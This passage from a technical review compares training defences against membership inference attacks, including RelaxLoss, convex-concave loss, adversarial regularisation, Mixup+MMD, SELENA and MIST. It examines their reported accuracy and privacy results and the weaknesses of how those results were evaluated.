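| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 3 | 33.2% | 35.1% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 0.5 | 41.4% | 41.4% | 99.7% |
| CH-MNIST | 0.2 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Texas100 | 2.5 | 52.3% | 55.3% | 67.1% |
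| Purchase100 | 0.8 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 99.8% |

The selection rule guarantees that no model in the table loses accuracy, so the table shows how much protection RelaxLoss achieved without such a loss. Other settings may lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so differences as small as 0.6 points could be chance.

The percentage changes in the RelaxLoss paper are relative, which makes some of them look larger than they are. The improvement of "up to 7.46%" is in top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, top-5 accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.7%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. The largest gain in ordinary accuracy was 3.3 points.

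An ablation on the CIFAR-100 ResNet separated the effects of gradient ascent and flattening. Flattening alone had limited effect, but adding it to gradient ascent improved test accuracy across a wide range of attack AUCs. Ascent thus seems to provide most of the protection, while flattening recovers accuracy lost through ascent.

Chen and colleagues also compared RelaxLoss with eight other defences: MemGuard, adversarial regularisation (which trains the model against a surrogate attacker), early stopping, dropout, label smoothing, a confidence penalty, self-distillation and DP-SGD. The strongest of these on the CIFAR datasets was DP-SGD, run with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. At comparable attack AUCs, RelaxLoss had higher test accuracy, by about 16% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on CIFAR-100 in relative terms. However, the confidence penalty did about as well as RelaxLoss on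 CH-MNIST, and label smoothing kept more accuracy on Texas100 and Purchase100 at moderate levels of protection, though it could not always reduce the attacks to chance level.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

Against most of the original attacks, RelaxLoss reduced attack accuracy to almost exactly 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. This result is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because Chen and colleagues chose the attack thresholds on undefended shadow models. Nearly all members have tiny losses in such models, so the best threshold might be 0.05. Suppose that in the defended model every member has a loss of 0.9 and every non-member a loss of 1.5. The attacker would then label every record a non-member and score exactly 50%, even though a threshold of 1.2 would separate the two groups perfectly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, with some thresholds,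 the attack did label every record the same way.

An adaptive attacker avoids this mistake by training the shadow models with RelaxLoss and the same α. Chen and colleagues tested this and reported the most accurate adaptive attack on each model. The next table compares it with the non-adaptive version of the same attack. The last column, calculated from the training and test accuracies they reported, is for an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly.

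| Model | Undefended | RelaxLoss, non-adaptive | RelaxLoss, adaptive | RelaxLoss, "member" if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 79.2% |
| CH-MNIST | 67.1% | 50.7% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Texas100 | 79.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
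| Purchase100 | 65.7% | 50.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

The defence still helps considerably on some models. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the adaptive attack is only 6 points better than guessing, compared with 37 points on the undefended model. On the CIFAR-100 VGG, the attack is still right 84.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 13.6% reduction, which leaves the attack advantage at 0.68, down from 0.95. Preserving accuracy had limited this network to a target loss of 0.5, at which it still classified 99.7% of members correctly but only 41.4% of non-members. RelaxLoss barely reduced this accuracy gap, which is large enough for an attacker to exploit without a loss threshold.

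Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that, on three of the seven models, checking whether the predicted label is correct would beat every adaptive attack they tried. Flattening may partly explain this, since it corrects predictions on training records without necessarily lowering their losses, so correctness can reveal membership even when the loss does not. They left out attacks that see only the predicted label because they considered them strictly weaker than the attacks they included.

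All these tests measure average success. The RelaxLoss experiments include neither LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published only in December 2021, nor any measurement at a low false positive rate. Aerni and colleagues later audited the defence with stronger attacks on individual records. Chen and colleagues did report the AUC by class for Texas100 (hospital records) and Purchase100 (shopping records). For the most exposed class, the AUC of the loss attack fell from 0.999 to 0.761 on Texas100 and from 0.875 to 0.722 on Purchase100. With the defence, the AUC over each dataset as a whole was below 0.6.

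## How does convex-concave loss spread the losses by ordinary descent?

Liu and colleagues presented convex-concave loss at ICML 2024. It aims to widen the spread of member losses by changing the loss function but not the optimiser, so every training step is an ordinary descent step. They argue that the ascent steps in RelaxLoss can make the weights oscillate near a local minimum, which destabilises training and lowers accuracy. They did not measure any oscillation, and their evidence is that RelaxLoss gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and privacy in their experiments. The flooding results suggest that moving back and forth can also help accuracy, by steering the weights towards flatter regions.

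### Why the curvature of the loss matters

Let p be the probability that the model gives a record's true class. Cross-entropy, −log p, is a convex function of p, so it falls steeply when p is small and flattens out as p approaches 1. A decreasing concave function falls slowly at first and then faster as p rises.

Suppose one model gives two members true-class probabilities of 0.6 each, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Both pairs have the same mean, but the average cross-entropy is 0.51 for the first model and 0.65 for the second, so training with cross-entropy favours the first. The concave function −exp(p) averages −1.82 for the first model and −1.90 for the second, so training with it favours the second model, whose probabilities are more spread out.

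Liu and colleagues generalise this in two theorems. Write 1 − m for the mean of p over the records and σ² for its variance. For a strictly convex loss ℓ that decreases in p and equals zero at p = 1,

E[ℓ(p)] ≥ A·m + (B/2)(m² + σ²)

where A is the steepness of the loss at p = 1 and B, which is never negative, is a lower bound on its second derivative. The proof expands the loss around p = 1 and uses the fact that the mean of (1 − p)² is m² + σ². For cross-entropy, A and B are both 1, so a higher variance raises the floor under the average loss. For a strictly concave loss, the second theorem gives

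E[ℓ(p)] = A·m + B(m² + σ²)

with B now zero or negative, so a higher variance goes with a lower average loss.

These theorems suggest which of two equally confident models training will favour, but they don't describe the path that training takes. The first concerns a lower bound on the loss, whereas training lowers the loss itself. In the second, B depends on how p is distributed, so the reward for each unit of variance isn't fixed. Both kinds of loss are also lowest when p is 1 for every record, which makes the variance zero. Finally, the theorems concern the variance of p. To relate this to the variance of the loss, Liu and colleagues assume that the model's outputs follow a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with a fixed mean.

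As an empirical check, they trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with focal loss, which in its standard form is −(1 − p)² log p. The training losses had a smaller variance than with cross-entropy, and a higher mean. They describe focal loss as more convex than cross-entropy at every p, but its second derivative is larger only when p is below about 0.79. At p = 1 its second derivative is zero, so B is zero and the first theorem implies nothing about the variance of its losses.

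The size of the gradients explains the result better. Compared with cross-entropy, focal loss gives a record at p = 0.1 a gradient about 1.2 times as large, and a record at p = 0.9 a gradient only 0.03 times as large. The losses of hard records fall toward those of easy records, which barely change, so the spread narrows. Convex-concave loss reverses this weighting.

### The loss and its gradient

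The loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and a concave term c(p):

α × (−log p) + (1 − α) × c(p)

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the target loss α in RelaxLoss. Liu and colleagues propose two concave terms, −exp(p) and −p − p²/2. Apart from a constant, the second is the start of the series expansion of −exp(p), so the two behave alike. Cross-entropy stays in the sum because the concave term has almost no gradient when p is close to zero, as it often is early in training.

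The sum is concave over at most part of the range. With α at 0.5, the exponential version is concave only above p = 0.70, and the quadratic version is convex everywhere. Neither meets the condition of the second theorem, but the added term reliably makes the loss less convex.

The effect on training is easier to see in the gradient with respect to z, the score the network assigns to the true class before converting scores into probabilities.

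1. Raising z slightly raises p at the rate p(1 − p).
2. Cross-entropy changes with p at the rate −1/p, so its gradient with respect to z is −(1 − p).
3. The term −exp(p) changes with p at the rate −exp(p), so its gradient with respect to z is −p(1 − p)exp(p). This is p·exp(p) times the cross-entropy gradient.
4. The weighted sum therefore has the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by α + (1 − α)p·exp(p).

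The same multiplier applies to the wrong-class scores. For the quadratic term, p(1 + p) replaces p·exp(p). The table below gives the values for α = 0.5, where "push" is the size of the gradient on the true-class score.

| True-class probability | Push, cross-entropy | Multiplier, exponential | Push, exponential | Multiplier, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
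| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.83 | 0.018 | 1.49 |

Convex-concave loss pushes confident records harder than cross-entropy does, and uncertain records less hard. For the exponential version, the two losses push equally hard at p = 0.57, whatever the value of α. At α = 0.5, a record at p = 0.1 still gets a larger push than one at p = 0.9, but the ratio is about three, compared with nine under cross-entropy. At α = 0.1, the record at p = 0.9 gets the larger push, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

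The multiplier never falls below α, so the push never changes direction. Liu and colleagues use this to show that the new gradient vanishes wherever the cross-entropy gradient does, so training can settle in the same place. In their CIFAR-10 runs at α = 0.5, convex-concave loss took no significantly longer to converge than cross-entropy. Settling in the same place is good for stability but can limit the privacy benefit. If the network is large enough to fit every member, cross-entropy settles where all member losses are close to zero. The extra spread can then last only if training ends, or something such as weight decay holds training back, before the hard records' losses also get close to zero.

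### What happens to hard records

In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues contrast their method with RelaxLoss using Chen and colleagues' variance formula, with the sign of the change reversed. A descent step widens the spread of losses if low losses fall faster than high ones. The slides attribute this property to concave terms in general, but it holds over only part of the range. The push from the exponential term alone, p(1 − p)exp(p), is greatest when the model's confidence p is about 0.62. Below that point, records with lower confidence move more slowly, so hard records fall behind. Above it, records with lower confidence move faster and catch up with the rest.

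A large group of members will probably end up with losses near zero, while a tail of hard members keeps higher losses. This raises the variance but does little to protect most members.

The delay could help protect the hard records themselves. An odd photograph is an easy target for LiRA because training on it usually lowers its loss a great deal. Fitting such records slowly should make that drop smaller. But the model also learns about rare cases from unusual records, so the delay may reduce accuracy on those cases. The delay is also temporary, because the loss makes the model fit a record faster once the record passes p = 0.57.

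*Prune to Protect* (2026) describes the most vulnerable records as hard ones that the model fits late, and recommends the opposite treatment, which is to learn them earlier. Its method, Weighted Loss InfoBatch, drops easy records during training and gives hard ones more weight, and the paper reports that this eases the conflict between privacy and accuracy. The two approaches may not contradict each other, since a record's final exposure depends on the whole course of training and not just on how strongly the loss pushes the model to fit it at one moment. But the experiments with convex-concave loss measured only averages, so the claim that slowing the learning of hard records protects them still needs a direct test on those records.

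### The experiments

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and simpler fully connected networks on Texas100 and Purchase100. For standard training, they split each dataset into four parts to train and test the target and shadow models, so the target models saw only a fraction of the usual training data, as in the RelaxLoss experiments.

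The seven rival defences were RelaxLoss, adversarial regularisation, dropout, label smoothing, a confidence penalty, early stopping and Mixup+MMD, which trains on blends of records and penalises differences between the model's outputs on training and held-out data. Of the eight attacks, one used a neural network trained on the model's full output. Five applied a threshold or simple rule to the loss, the confidence, two versions of the output's entropy, or whether the prediction was correct. The other two tested how the model responded to rotated or shifted copies of an image. The attacker knew the defence and its settings, and used them to train shadow models. This makes the results more credible than those of the main RelaxLoss comparison, in which the attacker tuned thresholds on undefended models.

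Liu and colleagues varied the strength of each defence and plotted attack advantage against test accuracy. The plots cover accuracies of roughly 79% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and roughly 42% to 51% on CIFAR-100. Among models at least as accurate as the undefended one, convex-concave loss had the lowest attack advantage throughout. They do not claim this for less accurate models.

The paper's main example is the loss attack on CIFAR-10. Among models at least as accurate as the undefended one, the best model trained with the quadratic version limited the attack advantage to 18.40%, compared with 29.67% for the best rival, dropout. This is a relative reduction of 38%, though the paper reports 62.01%, which is approximately the share of the advantage that remains. An attacker could get an advantage of about 18.40% by checking only whether the prediction is correct. For example, if a model correctly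 classifies every member and 81% of non-members, that check has an advantage of 19%.

To compare datasets, they fixed α at 0.5 and computed the P1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with accuracy and falls as the strongest of the eight attacks improves.

| Training | Texas100 | Purchase100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.551 | 0.858 | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.273 |
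| Exponential version | 0.608 | 0.864 | 0.609 | 0.797 | 0.480 |
| Quadratic version | 0.607 | 0.868 | 0.610 | 0.769 | 0.487 |

Both versions improve every score, but the gains on Purchase100 and ImageNet are about 0.01 or less. On CIFAR-10, if test accuracy was about 81% in each case, the scores correspond to an advantage for the strongest attack of roughly 32% without a defence, 27% with the quadratic version and 22% with the exponential one. The quadratic version does slightly better than the exponential one on three of the five datasets even though it is convex everywhere at this setting, so the benefit evidently doesn't require concavity.

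Some of the large gain on CIFAR-100 may come from scaling the loss rather than from its curvature. Liu and colleagues multiplied their loss by 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.05 on CIFAR-100, and left it unscaled elsewhere. They trained with weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Under their optimiser, multiplying the loss by 0.01 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 100 and multiplying the weight decay by 100, which could reduce overfitting by itself. They describe the scaling as part of their loss and report no separate test of its effect.

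Varying α gives better evidence for the concave term. As α fell on CIFAR-10, the variance of the losses rose and the strongest attack weakened. Small values of α also reduced accuracy somewhat through underfitting. As with RelaxLoss, though, changing α also changes the mean loss, so these results don't isolate the effect of the spread.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't break the trade-off between accuracy and privacy, and that its effect on label-only attacks remains unexplored. They did run attacks based on correctness and on altered images, but their theory concerns the spread of output values and doesn't explain why these attacks should fail. They cite LiRA but don't run it, and they report no true positive rate at a low false positive rate, where a wider spread can help the attacker according to their own Gaussian formula.

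### Later designs

More recent methods tend to select particular records or weights instead of reshaping the loss for every record. *United We Defend* (2026) concerns federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. It adds a loss term only for records with a large gap in loss, which are often outliers or close to a decision boundary. This term pulls the output towards the same kind of soft label that RelaxLoss uses for flattening. It also favours high entropy, which spreads the model's probability more evenly.

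In *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning*, Zhang, Hu and Wei (2024), the last of whom also worked on convex-concave loss, keep ordinary cross-entropy and add a penalty on the size of each weight. They first train the model normally, then calculate how strongly each weight affects the gap between the average member and non-member losses. They then train it further, penalising the most influential weights most heavily. In a CIFAR-10 network, the top 20% of weights accounted for 89% of the total influence. At one setting, the AUC of the loss attack fell from 0.719 to 0.535 and test accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.4%. An attack on the mean of the gradient, which requires access to the weights, still reached an AUC of 0.796, down from 0.981.

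Zhang and colleagues justify their method with the same Gaussian formula as the convex-concave loss paper, but they use it to argue for a smaller gap between the means, which is the safer goal, rather than a wider spread.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method against LiRA and RMIA, a newer attack that also uses reference models. The ten defences they compared it with included RelaxLoss but not convex-concave loss, which appears only as one of five defended models whose P1 score improved after the extra training. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* reports LiRA results for RelaxLoss models with five architectures, but nobody appears to have published a similar independent test of convex-concave loss. The weight penalty also needs non-member data during training, which convex-concave loss does not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set aside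 10,000 records for this purpose.

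## How can training make members behave like unseen records directly?

RelaxLoss and convex-concave loss adjust the losses on members without comparing them with anything else. A defender can also compare members with non-members during training. This requires a stand-in for the non-members, such as a set of held-out records or another model that hasn't trained on the record in question. The choice affects how much data and compute the defence needs, and whether it makes members resemble non-members as a group or one record at a time.

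### Training against a surrogate attacker

In adversarial regularisation, the defender trains a classifier and an attacker together. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, describe this as a min-max game between the classifier f and a surrogate attacker h, a neural network that estimates the probability that a record is a member. The classifier should minimise

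L(f) + λ × (the maximum over h of G(h))

L is the average loss on members and λ sets the weight of privacy. G is the attacker's gain, which rises as h approaches 1 on members and 0 on a separate reference set of non-members. Training alternates between the two networks.

1. The trainer draws a batch of members and a batch of reference records, and updates the surrogate to tell them apart. This step may repeat several times.
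2. The trainer draws a fresh batch of members and updates the classifier to reduce its loss plus λ × log h.

If the surrogate gives a member a membership probability of 0.9, the logarithm of that probability is −0.11. At 0.5, which represents complete uncertainty, the logarithm is −0.69. With λ at 3, the value used for the shopping dataset Purchase100, lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 improves the objective as much as cutting the record's cross-entropy loss by 1.76.

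If both networks are flexible enough and training finds the solution, a theorem about generative adversarial networks (GANs) implies that the classifier's outputs have the same distribution on members and non-members, so the surrogate can do no better than guessing. The reported results come close to this. The last column of the table is again for the attack that only checks whether the prediction is correct, and is calculated from the training and test accuracies.

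| Model | Test accuracy, undefended | Test accuracy, defended | Attack accuracy, undefended | Attack accuracy, defended | "Member" if correct, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 80.1% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| Texas100 | 51.9% | 47.5% | 63.0% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6% | 67.6% | 54.5% | 51.0% | 56.4% |

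In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020) noticed from the published figures that the trivial attack, which only checks whether the model's prediction is correct, beats the neural network on every defended model. The trivial attack also does better on the undefended AlexNet, where it would have scored 77% and the network scored 53.2%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Nasr and colleagues averaged the probability that the attacker gave to the right answer, so an attacker who was always right but only 55% sure would score 55%.

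The game removes only the differences that the surrogate has found, so a weak surrogate gives weak protection. In the formula, h takes the record itself, but the network that Nasr and colleagues built receives only the classifier's probabilities and the true label, so it can't learn that a loss of 0.1 is normal for one cat photograph and suspicious for another. LiRA estimates those differences between records, and even a perfect solution to the game with this surrogate could leave them in place.

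The reference set also has to be large. With 20,000 training records from Purchase100, the attack was 59.2% accurate when the reference set had 1,000 records and 51.6% when it had 20,000. If the reference records are taken from the training data, the classifier has fewer records to train on. Fang and Kim (2024), in *Center-Based Relaxed Learning Against Membership Inference Attacks*, give this as one of the main reasons for adversarial regularisation's low accuracy in their tests. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with data augmentation, it cut test accuracy from 58.1% to 49.0%, while the AUC of a neural network attack stayed at 0.87.

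### Matching two distributions with Mixup+MMD

Li and colleagues replaced the surrogate attacker with a fixed measure of distance. They had tested seven attacks and found that the best one's advantage was usually between one and two times the gap between training and test accuracy. They concluded that a defence has to bring training accuracy down to test accuracy without lowering test accuracy.

Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares two sets of values by how similar the values are within each set and across the sets. Similarity comes from a kernel, here a Gaussian one, which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance is

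MMD² = (mean similarity within the first set) + (mean similarity within the second set) − 2 × (mean similarity across the sets)

Suppose two members both have a true-class probability of 0.7, and two validation records have 0.5 and 0.9. The means are equal, so a penalty on their difference would be zero. With a kernel width of 0.2, the similarity is 0.61 for values 0.2 apart and 0.14 for values 0.4 apart. The mean similarity is 1 within the members, 0.57 within the validation records (counting each record's similarity to itself) and 0.61 across the sets. MMD² is therefore about 0.35, and training would push the members apart until their spread also matched that of the validation records.

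MMD matches populations and ignores which record contributes which value, so the distance falls to zero if the two members have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 in either order. An easy photograph at 0.5 and a strange one at 0.9 would satisfy the penalty just as well as the reverse, but the strange one would then stand out to an attacker who knows what probability to expect for it.

Training with the penalty works as follows.

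1. The trainer blends pairs of training records and their labels, a technique called mixup. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog".
2. The trainer computes the ordinary loss on the blends.
3. For a batch of training records and a batch of validation records from the same class, the trainer computes the MMD between the model's full probability outputs and adds it to the loss.
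4. The trainer updates the model using only the part of the MMD gradient that comes from the training records, so the model does not start to fit the validation set.

Li and colleagues add mixup because MMD alone also tends to lower test accuracy. On image data, mixup raises it enough to compensate, but on Purchase100, whose features are all zeros and ones, mixup did harm, so they left it out.

They chose the largest penalty that lowered test accuracy by less than about one percentage point, and let the attacker train shadow models with the same defence. Averaged over five networks, the best attack's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 57.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.8% to 63.3% on CIFAR-100. Results varied widely between networks, and for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 91.1% to 80.0%. Most of the remaining leakage came from the gap between training and test accuracy, since an attacker who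 only checked whether predictions were correct would have reached about 62% on CIFAR-100. Validation records leaked almost nothing, as attacks on them were at most 50.7% accurate.

The validation set was as large as the training set, and a defender could train on those extra records instead, so the comparison with undefended models favours the defence too much. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images cut the best attack's accuracy from 63.0% to 58.4%. Mixup+MMD achieved a similar 58.6% with 10,000 training images and 10,000 held out. On CIFAR-100 the defence did clearly better, with an attack accuracy of 57.3% against 69.4% for the larger training set.

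### Teachers that never trained on the record

SELENA needs no held-out set because each of its models leaves out a different subset of the training records. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's two stages.

1. The trainer draws overlapping random subsets of the training data and trains a separate model on each, 25 by default.
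2. For each training record, the trainer averages the predictions of only those models whose subsets left it out.
3. The trainer uses these averages as soft labels and trains one new model, the student, on the whole training set. Users query only the student.

Suppose models trained on a photograph of a cat from a strange angle give it a "cat" probability of 0.95, while models not trained on it give an average of 0.3. The student's target for that photograph is 0.3, while its target for an ordinary cat might be 0.97. Each record's target estimates what a model would output for that record if it had not trained on it. This is close to the per-record threshold in the theory of Sablayrolles and colleagues.

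The defender could skip the student and answer every query with the models that left the record out. Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who queries such an ensemble once with the record itself can do no better than guess. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar defence, MIAShield, which excludes models trained on the queried record. The student avoids two problems with the ensemble. The ensemble has to recognise the record, so an attacker who changes a few pixels may get past the lookup and reach models that trained on the original. It is also slow, because it must search the training set and run several models for every query.

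But the proof does not extend to the student. A record has no influence on its own soft label, but some of the teachers that label its neighbours were trained on it. Aerni and colleagues describe SELENA as a heuristic imitation of PATE, a method that has a privacy proof but needs public data and added noise. SELENA does not add the noise, so nothing limits how much the neighbours' labels reveal about the record.

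Tang and colleagues report that SELENA lowered test accuracy by no more than 3.9% on CIFAR-100, Purchase100 and Texas100. They also report that it reduced the attack advantage by a factor of up to 4.0 compared with an undefended model, and up to 2.1 compared with adversarial regularisation. The accuracy result may depend on the set-up. When Li, Li and Ribeiro, who also proposed Mixup+MMD, tested SELENA in *MIST* (2023), it lost more than 25% of test accuracy on Texas100 and took 17 times as long as ordinary training. An auditor who wants 100 shadow models has to train 2,600 networks, so Li, Li and Ribeiro ran SELENA on only some of their models.

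Other distillation defences differ mainly in which records the student trains on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes Distillation for Membership Privacy, in which a teacher trained on the private data labels a separate unlabelled set and the student trains on the records the teacher is most confident about. Two variants, complementary and pseudo complementary knowledge distillation, use only the private training set, as SELENA does. Distillation can be hard without the separate set. When Li and colleagues tried distillation on a CIFAR-10 AlexNet in 2020, the best attack was barely better than guessing, but test accuracy fell from 65.3% to 55.1%, and training failed altogether on three other datasets.

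### Sparing the records that need no protection

MIST (membership-invariant subspace training) aims for the same per-record match with much less compute. It is based on the premise that a model behaves much the same on most records whether or not it trained on them, so softening every prediction sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the related finding that models which generalise well can still leak a small subset of their training data.

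Ideally, removing any one record from the training set would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Checking this directly would require training an extra model for each record, so MIST uses a few copies of one model instead. Each epoch has four steps.

1. The trainer splits the training data into two to four separate subsets and makes a copy of the current model for each.
2. Each copy trains on its own subset.
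3. Each copy then takes further steps to reduce its cross-difference, the sum over its own records of |p − p̄|. Here p is the copy's true-class probability for the record and p̄ is the average from the other copies.
4. The trainer averages the weights of the copies to get the model for the next epoch.

If a copy gives the strange cat a probability of 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the third step pulls 0.9 down towards 0.3. If the copy gives an ordinary cat 0.97 and the others average 0.95, its prediction hardly changes. This is only because the gap is small, since the slope of |p − p̄| is the same for large and small differences. A squared difference, which pushes harder on large gaps, gave nearly identical results.

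MIST's comparison is less clean than SELENA's because, after the first epoch, all the copies start from an averaged model that has already trained on every record. The other copies skip the strange cat in the current epoch, but they inherit whatever the model memorised about it in earlier ones. MIST therefore slows memorisation but has no teacher that is free of it.

Li and colleagues tested the method, combined with mixup on the image datasets, against LiRA and CANARY, which alters the queried image to make models trained with and without the record disagree as much as possible. The attacker knew the defence and used it to train 100 shadow models. Averaged over three networks, the strongest attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 12.8% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.9% to 3.0% on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These tests are much harder than the ones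 originally used to evaluate the other methods. The results also cast some doubt on the premise. Li and colleagues write that LiRA finds fewer than 5% of members at this FPR, but the strongest attack found more than a third of members on their undefended CIFAR-100 models.

Some of the protection comes from the averaging. Training on subsets and merging the copies weakened LiRA and preserved accuracy even without the cross-difference step. The accuracy gains from averaging and mixup let Li and colleagues set a stronger penalty before accuracy dropped below the undefended level.

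### Matching without non-members

Two further methods aim to make a model behave similarly on members and non-members without comparing the two groups during training. Fang and Kim's centre-based relaxed learning extends RelaxLoss and tries to reduce the model's confidence on members while keeping it high on non-members.

The first change limits how large the class scores can grow. If g is the vector of scores, the loss uses g/(1 + τ‖g‖) instead. The length of this vector stays below 1/τ, so the model can't lower the loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores. RelaxLoss's target then applies to this altered loss.

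The second change acts on the features, the internal representation of a record that the last layer uses to compute its scores. Each class has a learned centre, and training pulls a record's features towards the centre of its class until the average squared distance reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, even epochs increase the distance, and odd epochs pull each record's features towards the centre with weight p, its true-class probability, and towards the origin with weight 1 − p. A record with p = 0.8 would settle four-fifths of the way from the origin to the centre. Fang and Kim reason that if a class is compact, the features of an unseen cat will fall among those of the cats the model trained on, so it will get a similar prediction.

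The loss does not enforce this for non-members, so the evidence must come from tests. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a neural network attack had an AUC of 0.88 without a defence, 0.77 with RelaxLoss and 0.60 with the new method. The new method also had the highest test accuracy of the three (71.5%, against 70.3% undefended). Its lead over RelaxLoss was smaller on CIFAR-100 and almost absent on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 still classified 79.7% of members and 57.5% of non-members correctly, which gives the simplest attack an advantage of 0.22. The main results are AUCs, which can hide the exposure of individual records. The method also has five settings to tune, while RelaxLoss has essentially one.

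*TIER* (Sharma, Fok and Thing, 2026) addresses an attack on services that explain their predictions, which may return a map of the pixels that mattered most. The attacker masks those pixels a few at a time and records how the model's confidence falls, which it tends to do faster for members. TIER simulates this attack during training. After five ordinary epochs, the trainer uses the model's gradients to find the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels in each image, masks them, and adds two penalties to the loss. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the masked prediction is from the original. The other is the variance of the confidence drops within the batch.

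TIER was tested only against this kind of attack, using seven ways of producing the maps. On CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy fell from 79–87% to 58–60%, and test accuracy fell from 48% to 42%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 12–37% to at most 0.15%, and test accuracy fell by one point.

Two results suggest that a better-informed attacker would do better than the reported attacks. First, the defended CIFAR-100 model classified 74% of members and 42% of non-members correctly, so guessing that every correctly classified record is a member would be 66% accurate, more than any of the reported attacks. Second, the difference between members and non-members reversed instead of disappearing. With 10% of pixels masked, the average KL divergence was 2.6 for members and 2.2 for non-members without TIER, and 0.12 and 0.18 with it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov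 statistic, a standard measure of separation that equals 1 when two groups don't overlap, rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The significance levels imply only about a hundred values per group, possibly batch averages, so the statistic is weak evidence about single records. The reversal is unsurprising, since the penalties apply only to members and train the model to be unusually steady on them.

### Data, cost and the unit of matching

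The training times below are relative to ordinary training and come from Li and colleagues, who timed four of the methods on one AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Data set aside | Training time | Models stored | What training compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Reference set, 10% to 100% of the training set's size | 5.9 times | 1 | Outputs on members and non-members, as groups |
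| Mixup+MMD | Validation set as large as the training set | 2.6 times | 1 | Outputs on members and non-members, by class |
| SELENA | None | 17 times | 26 | Each record with models that never trained on it |
| MIST with mixup | None | 1.8 times | 4 | Each record with copies that skipped it in that epoch |
| Centre-based relaxed learning | None | Not timed; adds one centre per class | 1 | Each member's features with its class centre |
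| TIER | None | Not timed; adds three masked versions of each image | 1 | Each member with masked versions of itself |

Li and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a defence matches groups of records or single records. They ran LiRA on 100 undefended AlexNets, picked the 1,000 records whose "in" and "out" curves overlapped least, and measured how many of them the strongest attack found in defended models. All the defences in the next table lowered test accuracy by less than one point. DP-SGD used too little noise to give a meaningful guarantee. The figures are TPRs at an FPR of 1%.

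| Defence | CIFAR-10, all members | CIFAR-10, most exposed 1,000 | CIFAR-100, all members | CIFAR-100, most exposed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 43.9% | 27.7% | 8.2% | 83.3% |
| Mixup+MMD | 9.8% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 52.6% |
| DP-SGD | 5.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% | 18.8% |
| MIST with mixup | 5.3% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 16.1% |

On CIFAR-10, Mixup+MMD halved the exposure of members overall but barely reduced it for the most exposed members. On CIFAR-100, adversarial regularisation cut overall exposure by two-thirds, but the most exposed records became easier to find. Its 43.9% on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain and may be an error or a failed run. MIST has the lowest figure in every column, although DP-SGD comes close on CIFAR-100 without comparing any records.

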